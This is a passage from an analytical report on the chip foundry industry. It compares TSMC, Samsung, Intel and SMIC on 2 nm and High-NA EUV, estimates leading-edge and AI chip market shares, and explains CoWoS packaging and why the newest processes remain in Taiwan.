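TSMC sued Liang in 2011, accusing him of passing trade secrets to Samsung. Liang won in the first court, but TSMC won on appeal, and Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. TSMC also argued that even if he had leaked nothing, his advice on which direction to take would have saved Samsung a lot of time. That is plausible, and hiring people with such experience is one way a rival with enough money could catch up. Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017 and led its work on 7 nm.

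Samsung lost its lead. It made Nvidia's gaming chips from 2020, but TSMC made the A100, Nvidia's main AI chip of that year, and Nvidia moved its next generation of gaming chips to TSMC in 2022. Qualcomm also moved its top phone processor from Samsung's 4 nm process to TSMC's that year, and Google moved its phone processors to TSMC in 2025. Korean press reports blamed low yields for Qualcomm's move, but Samsung did not publish figures that would confirm or refute this.

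Samsung also competes with many of its potential customers. It sells phones against Apple and Google, and its Exynos processors are an alternative to Qualcomm's. This gives them a reason to prefer TSMC, but all three still bought from Samsung when its process or price suited them. Qualcomm had been a foundry customer for about a decade by 2018. Nvidia also left, although it had less reason to worry because Samsung did not sell competing graphics cards. Poor manufacturing results therefore explain the losses better than the conflict of interest, though the conflict probably made customers quicker to leave.

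Samsung continued to adopt new technology early. In June 2022 it began producing 3 nm chips with a new kind of transistor whose gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. TSMC kept the older design for N3 and did not switch until N2, more than three years later.

### The race to 2 nm

Reaching the market first has mattered little at 2 nm so far. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first product was not due until the third quarter. These were Intel's Panther Lake PC processor and Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone processor. Both companies were making their own chips, so neither had to persuade an outside customer to trust a new process.

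TSMC started volume production of its N2 process in the last quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, N2 brought in 8 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, according to the call transcript in 张, which comes to more than $3 billion. TSMC expects to more than double its annual N2 capacity in 2027. Samsung's foundry has won significant new orders in 2026 but is still far behind TSMC (Farooqui, 2026, *Despite uptick, Samsung foundry revenue remained far behind TSMC in Q2 2026*).

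On its July 2026 earnings call, summarized in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), TSMC acknowledged that its rivals had money and government support but argued that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust would decide the competition. TSMC has an interest in saying so, but customers' orders support the claim. Customers have to commit to a process long before they know its final yield, and a supplier's record is some of the best evidence they have.

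### Waiting for High-NA

The next generation of EUV machines, called High-NA, raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. By the formula above, this lowers the limit from about 10 nm to about 6 nm. TSMC (2026) plans to use the machines in volume production from 2030. Intel has already begun small-scale production with them and will use them for its 14A process, due in high volume in 2028, according to Bits&Chips. Samsung also plans to start in 2030.

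TSMC is waiting because of the cost. Each High-NA machine costs about $400 million, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Rejects High-NA EUV Investment Concerns, Confirms Purchase for R&D Use* (2026), and TSMC has bought them only for research so far. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, expects the technology to be mature and affordable enough by 2030. High-NA machines also print only half the area per exposure that standard EUV machines do, so a big AI chip needs two exposures joined together. TSMC and ASML are developing larger masks to remove this limit, but don't expect production systems to be ready for them until 2033.

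Moving to High-NA sooner could save Intel money because one High-NA exposure can replace several ordinary EUV exposures. According to IBM researchers cited by TechPowerUp, a High-NA exposure costs up to 2.5 times as much as an ordinary one, but replacing four ordinary exposures with one High-NA exposure reduces costs by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1. At 2.5 times the cost, High-NA is cheaper for a layer that would otherwise need three exposures, but more expensive for one that would need two. Intel would also gain experience with the machines two years before TSMC.

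TSMC's success with N7 supports waiting while the older machines still give high yields, but Intel's 10 nm process shows the risk of relying on them for too long. Intel's chief financial officer has said that defects on 14A are falling faster than expected and that "we have not seen this performance since 22nm", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. Intel introduced 22 nm in 2011, before the delays began.

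## How much AI chip production does TSMC hold, and how much of it is in Taiwan?

Two research firms put TSMC's 2026 market share at 72.5 percent and about 44 percent, but neither figure measures its share of AI chips.

The higher figure comes from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 72.5 percent of all foundry revenue, Samsung 5.9 percent and SMIC 5.4 percent. These shares cover every kind of chip a foundry makes, including cheap power controllers for televisions, but exclude the processors Intel makes for itself.

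The lower figure, 44 percent, is a forecast for the whole year by the research firm IDC. Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, calls it TSMC's "foundry market share", but the arithmetic suggests it is a share of the much wider market IDC calls "Foundry 2.0". That market also includes the factories of companies that make their own non-memory chips, firms that package and test chips, and makers of masks. When IDC published its forecast in March, TSMC expected its revenue to grow by about 30 percent, from $122 billion to about $159 billion, which is 44 percent of IDC's $360 billion forecast for the wider market. TSMC now expects revenue growth of about 44 percent, according to 张, so its share of that market is probably higher than IDC forecast.

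### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

The often repeated claim that Taiwan makes about 90 percent of advanced chips goes back to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. They estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for processors and other logic chips below 10 nm, and South Korea had the other 8 percent. Phone processors took up much of that capacity at the time. The figures count the wafers that fabs could have processed, whether or not anyone ordered them. They exclude Intel's 10 nm process, which was comparable to the foundries' 7 nm processes.

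People often quote Taiwan's share as TSMC's share. The two were the same in 2019, because TSMC was the only company in Taiwan with a leading-edge process and ran it nowhere else. They now differ because TSMC also has a leading-edge fab in Arizona.

*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), from the same two organisations, puts 69 percent of 2022 capacity below 10 nm in Taiwan and 31 percent in South Korea. Samsung had expanded, but so had TSMC, and such a large change in three years suggests that the two reports also counted capacity differently. A half-empty Samsung fab counts in full toward South Korea's share, because the figures measure capacity rather than production.

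### An estimate for the leading edge

Revenue is a better guide to what customers buy, and TSMC publishes each node's share of its wafer revenue. The third-quarter figures below match those in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026). TSMC (2026) gives the second-quarter figures, and Motley Fool's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* gives the figures for the year before.

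| Node family | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | none | 3% | 8% |
| 3 nm | 23% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 nm | 37% | 33% | 28% |
| 7 nm | 14% | 11% | 10% |

TSMC's 5, 3 and 2 nm process families brought in 66 percent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The company also earns revenue from other work, including advanced packaging, which brought in nearly a tenth of its total in 2025. If wafers account for 85 percent of TSMC's revenue, its leading-edge wafers brought in about $22.6 billion that quarter. Samsung's foundry brought in $3.26 billion from all its processes.

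Even if every Samsung wafer had been leading-edge, TSMC would have had 87 percent of the two companies' combined leading-edge revenue. If half of Samsung's revenue had come from the leading edge, TSMC's share would have been 93 percent. Counting all of Samsung's and SMIC's revenue as leading-edge lowers TSMC's share to 78 percent, but SMIC mostly sells much older chips.

TSMC's share of AI chips is harder to calculate. Its high-performance computing category supplied 68 percent of revenue in the third quarter, but this includes network chips and processors for PCs and ordinary servers. TSMC put AI accelerators at a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, compared with 58 percent for high-performance computing as a whole. In January 2026 it forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by an average of 55 to 60 percent a year over five years. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing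 Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman, C.C. Wei, called the outlook "stronger than what we said before". If accelerator sales grow by 60 percent in 2026 and total revenue by 44 percent, accelerators will bring in about a fifth of the total. AI data centres also buy many of the other high-performance computing chips, so they contribute more revenue than accelerator sales alone.

The designers' choice of manufacturer gives a clearer picture. TSMC makes all the chips in this table.

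| Designer and chip | Process | Source of the process name |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 4NP, in the N5 family | Nvidia |
| Nvidia Rubin | N3 family | Press reports |
| AMD Instinct MI350 | N3 family for computing, 6 nm for the base | AMD |
| Google Ironwood TPU | N3 family | Press reports |
| Apple M5 | N3 family | Apple |

Apple's M5 is a processor for laptops and tablets that also runs AI models, while the others are data-centre accelerators. Blackwell appears under 5 nm in TSMC's accounts because TSMC counts its 4 nm variants there, according to heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*.

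### CoWoS packaging

An AI accelerator needs to move data between its processor and memory very quickly, so designers place the processor next to stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC mounts both on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring. It then attaches the interposer to a substrate, which connects the unit to a circuit board.

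CoWoS also gets around a limit on chip size. A standard EUV or DUV machine can print at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², in one exposure, so designers have to join several chips to make a bigger processor. TSMC now produces packages with five times that area, about 4,300 mm². Wei said in October that he thought no other company could do this, according to 张. TSMC is developing versions with nine and 14 times the area.

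Larger packages leave more of a round wafer unused. If the packages are square, about 12 of the current size fit on a 300 mm wafer, covering roughly three quarters of it. Only three of the 14-times size would fit, covering half. To control costs, TSMC is developing a version called CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers.

Packaging ties customers to TSMC partly because engineers have to design the processor's contacts to match the package, so changing to another supplier's package means redesigning and retesting. Buying both wafers and packaging from TSMC also makes one company responsible for failures, which matters because one bad connection can ruin a unit containing several working processors and memory stacks.

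TSMC's customers are less tied to its packaging than they used to be because TSMC can't keep up with demand. Zeng reports a target of 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month, but some orders still go to ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company that attaches units to substrates and tests chips. In July Wei described TSMC's packaging capacity as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed EMIB-T, Intel's competing method, on the grounds that more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. So a customer can leave CoWoS and still depend on TSMC for its processors.

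### AI chips from Samsung, Intel and SMIC

Some AI chip orders have gone to other manufacturers, but only a few of these are known to be in production.

| Customer and product | Manufacturer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend accelerators | SMIC | In production |
| Samsung's memory business, HBM4 base chips | Samsung | In production |
| Tesla, AI6 | Samsung | Contracted |
| Nvidia, Groq 3 LPU | Samsung | Ordered by March 2026 |
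| Unnamed customer, 18A-P process | Intel | Contracted, product undisclosed |
| Microsoft, EMIB | Intel | Contracted, packaging only |
| Google and Amazon, AI chips | Samsung | Only discussed, according to press reports |

Tesla's agreement with Samsung is worth $16.5 billion and runs from July 2025 to the end of 2033, or about $2 billion a year. That would add about 15 percent to Samsung's current foundry revenue, whereas TSMC takes in that much about every four days. The AI6 is meant for cars and robots as well as data centres, and Tesla has split production of its predecessor, the AI5, between Samsung and TSMC.

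Nvidia, which placed the order, is also one of TSMC's biggest customers. The Groq 3 LPU is a specialised accelerator for running AI models. Nvidia sells it alongside its main processors, which TSMC still makes. The HBM4 base chip sits at the bottom of a memory stack and controls it. Samsung's foundry makes the base chip on a 4 nm process, so Samsung can gain from the AI boom even when TSMC makes the processor.

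Google and Amazon would be more important customers for Samsung, since both design accelerators that they use at scale. But even a firm order would take time to affect production. Wei said in July that choosing a process, testing it, preparing capacity and reaching high volume takes about five years. He has an interest in making a switch sound difficult, and a customer using an existing Samsung process could probably move faster.

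Huawei is the only large AI chip designer that has had to do without TSMC. US export rules cut it off in 2020, and SMIC now makes Huawei's accelerators without EUV. Some Huawei accelerators still contained TSMC chips. In 2024, after researchers found one of these chips, TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose chip matched it.

### Why the newest processes stayed in Taiwan

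TSMC develops its processes in Hsinchu. When a new process enters production nearby, the engineers who designed it can go to the fab and work on its defects. N2 production is growing in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, which are on the same high-speed rail line. In a 2022 interview with the Brookings Institution, Morris Chang said the line lets TSMC move engineers between its Taiwanese sites without moving their families. At MIT the next year, he said that a machine that breaks down at 1 a.m. will be fixed by 2 a.m. in Taiwan, but not until the next day in the United States.

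TSMC's suppliers of chemicals, parts and repairs have also developed around its Taiwanese fabs. In Arizona, the company had trouble finding enough workers who could install its equipment. In 2023 it sent technicians from Taiwan and postponed the first fab's opening to 2025, although production started in the last quarter of 2024.

Chang has put more emphasis on cost. He told Brookings that making chips in the United States cost about 50 percent more than in Taiwan, based on 25 years of experience at TSMC's WaferTech fab, and later in 2022 he put the difference at 55 percent. Newer estimates are lower. TechInsights calculated in 2025 that processing a wafer costs less than 10 percent more in Arizona than in Taiwan, because most of the expense is equipment, which is priced about the same everywhere. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that year that AMD pays between 5 and 20 percent more for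 chips from Arizona.

Su was talking about prices and Chang about costs, so both could be right. At a gross margin of 66 percent, TSMC spends about 34 cents to produce a dollar's worth of chips. If costs rose by half, it could recover the extra 17 cents by raising its price 17 percent.

TechInsights' estimate is harder to reconcile with Chang's, and TSMC's accounts are closer to Chang's, at least for now. The company expects its overseas fabs to lower its overall gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. If those fabs bring in a tenth of revenue, which is probably too high, each dollar of their 2026 sales would cost about 52 cents to produce, compared with 32 cents at home, or about 60 percent more. If they bring in a twentieth, the cost would be 72 cents. Some of this gap is temporary, because a new fab has to write off machines before it has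 enough orders to fill them. Some of it comes from TSMC's Japanese fab, whose older processes would have lower margins anywhere.

Keeping production near research and Taiwan's rules are better explanations than cost for why the newest processes stay in Taiwan, because a cost difference applies to old and new processes alike. Taiwan's government must approve large investments abroad, and in late 2025 Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister for science and technology, said that TSMC could only use processes abroad that were at least two generations behind its newest. Arizona's N4 meets that test now that Taiwan makes N2. N3 will meet it in 2027 only if officials count A16, TSMC's successor to N2, as a separate generation.

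### Arizona and the next fabs

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes N4 wafers for customers including Apple, AMD and, since October 2025, Nvidia. TSMC had no advanced packaging plant in the United States when the fab produced its first Blackwell wafers, so the chips still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. The packaging and testing company ASE is also Taiwanese, and according to Zeng, Taiwanese and Chinese companies together hold more than 70 percent of the outsourced packaging and testing market.

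TSMC does not publish the revenue of its Arizona fab. If the fab processes 30,000 wafers a month, the minimum that Shang-Yi Chiang thinks is competitive, and sells them for $20,000 each, its revenue is $1.8 billion a quarter. That would have been about 8 percent of TSMC's leading-edge revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The other 92 percent would have come from Taiwan, because none of TSMC's other overseas fabs makes anything newer than 12 nm. Taiwan would then have had at least 80 percent of TSMC and Samsung's combined leading-edge foundry revenue, even if all of Samsung's foundry revenue were leading-edge.

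TSMC still makes all of its 3 and 2 nm chips in Taiwan, and these processes are growing fastest. The 5 nm family, the only leading-edge one TSMC produces in Arizona, fell from 37 to 28 percent of the company's wafer revenue in a year. Revenue from 5 nm probably still rose slightly, since TSMC's total revenue grew by 41 percent.

TSMC's second Arizona fab is due to start 3 nm production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned but almost five years after production began in Taiwan. A fab in Japan is due to follow in 2028. Meanwhile, TSMC is adding two more 3 nm fabs in Tainan, one due in the first half of 2027 and the other in the first half of 2028, and is converting 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to 3 nm.

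In July, TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. Wei said this probably meant four or more additional fabs, counting packaging plants, but gave no firm schedule. When the total was still $165 billion, TSMC said about 30 percent of its capacity for 2 nm and newer processes would eventually be in Arizona. It is also evaluating sites in Texas and, according to 张, discussing whether it could use Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such plant.

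TSMC plans to build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six plants abroad over the next several years. About 70 percent of the planned plants are in Taiwan, but Taiwan's share of the new capacity could be quite different, because the plants vary in size and the 13 include packaging plants that make no processors.
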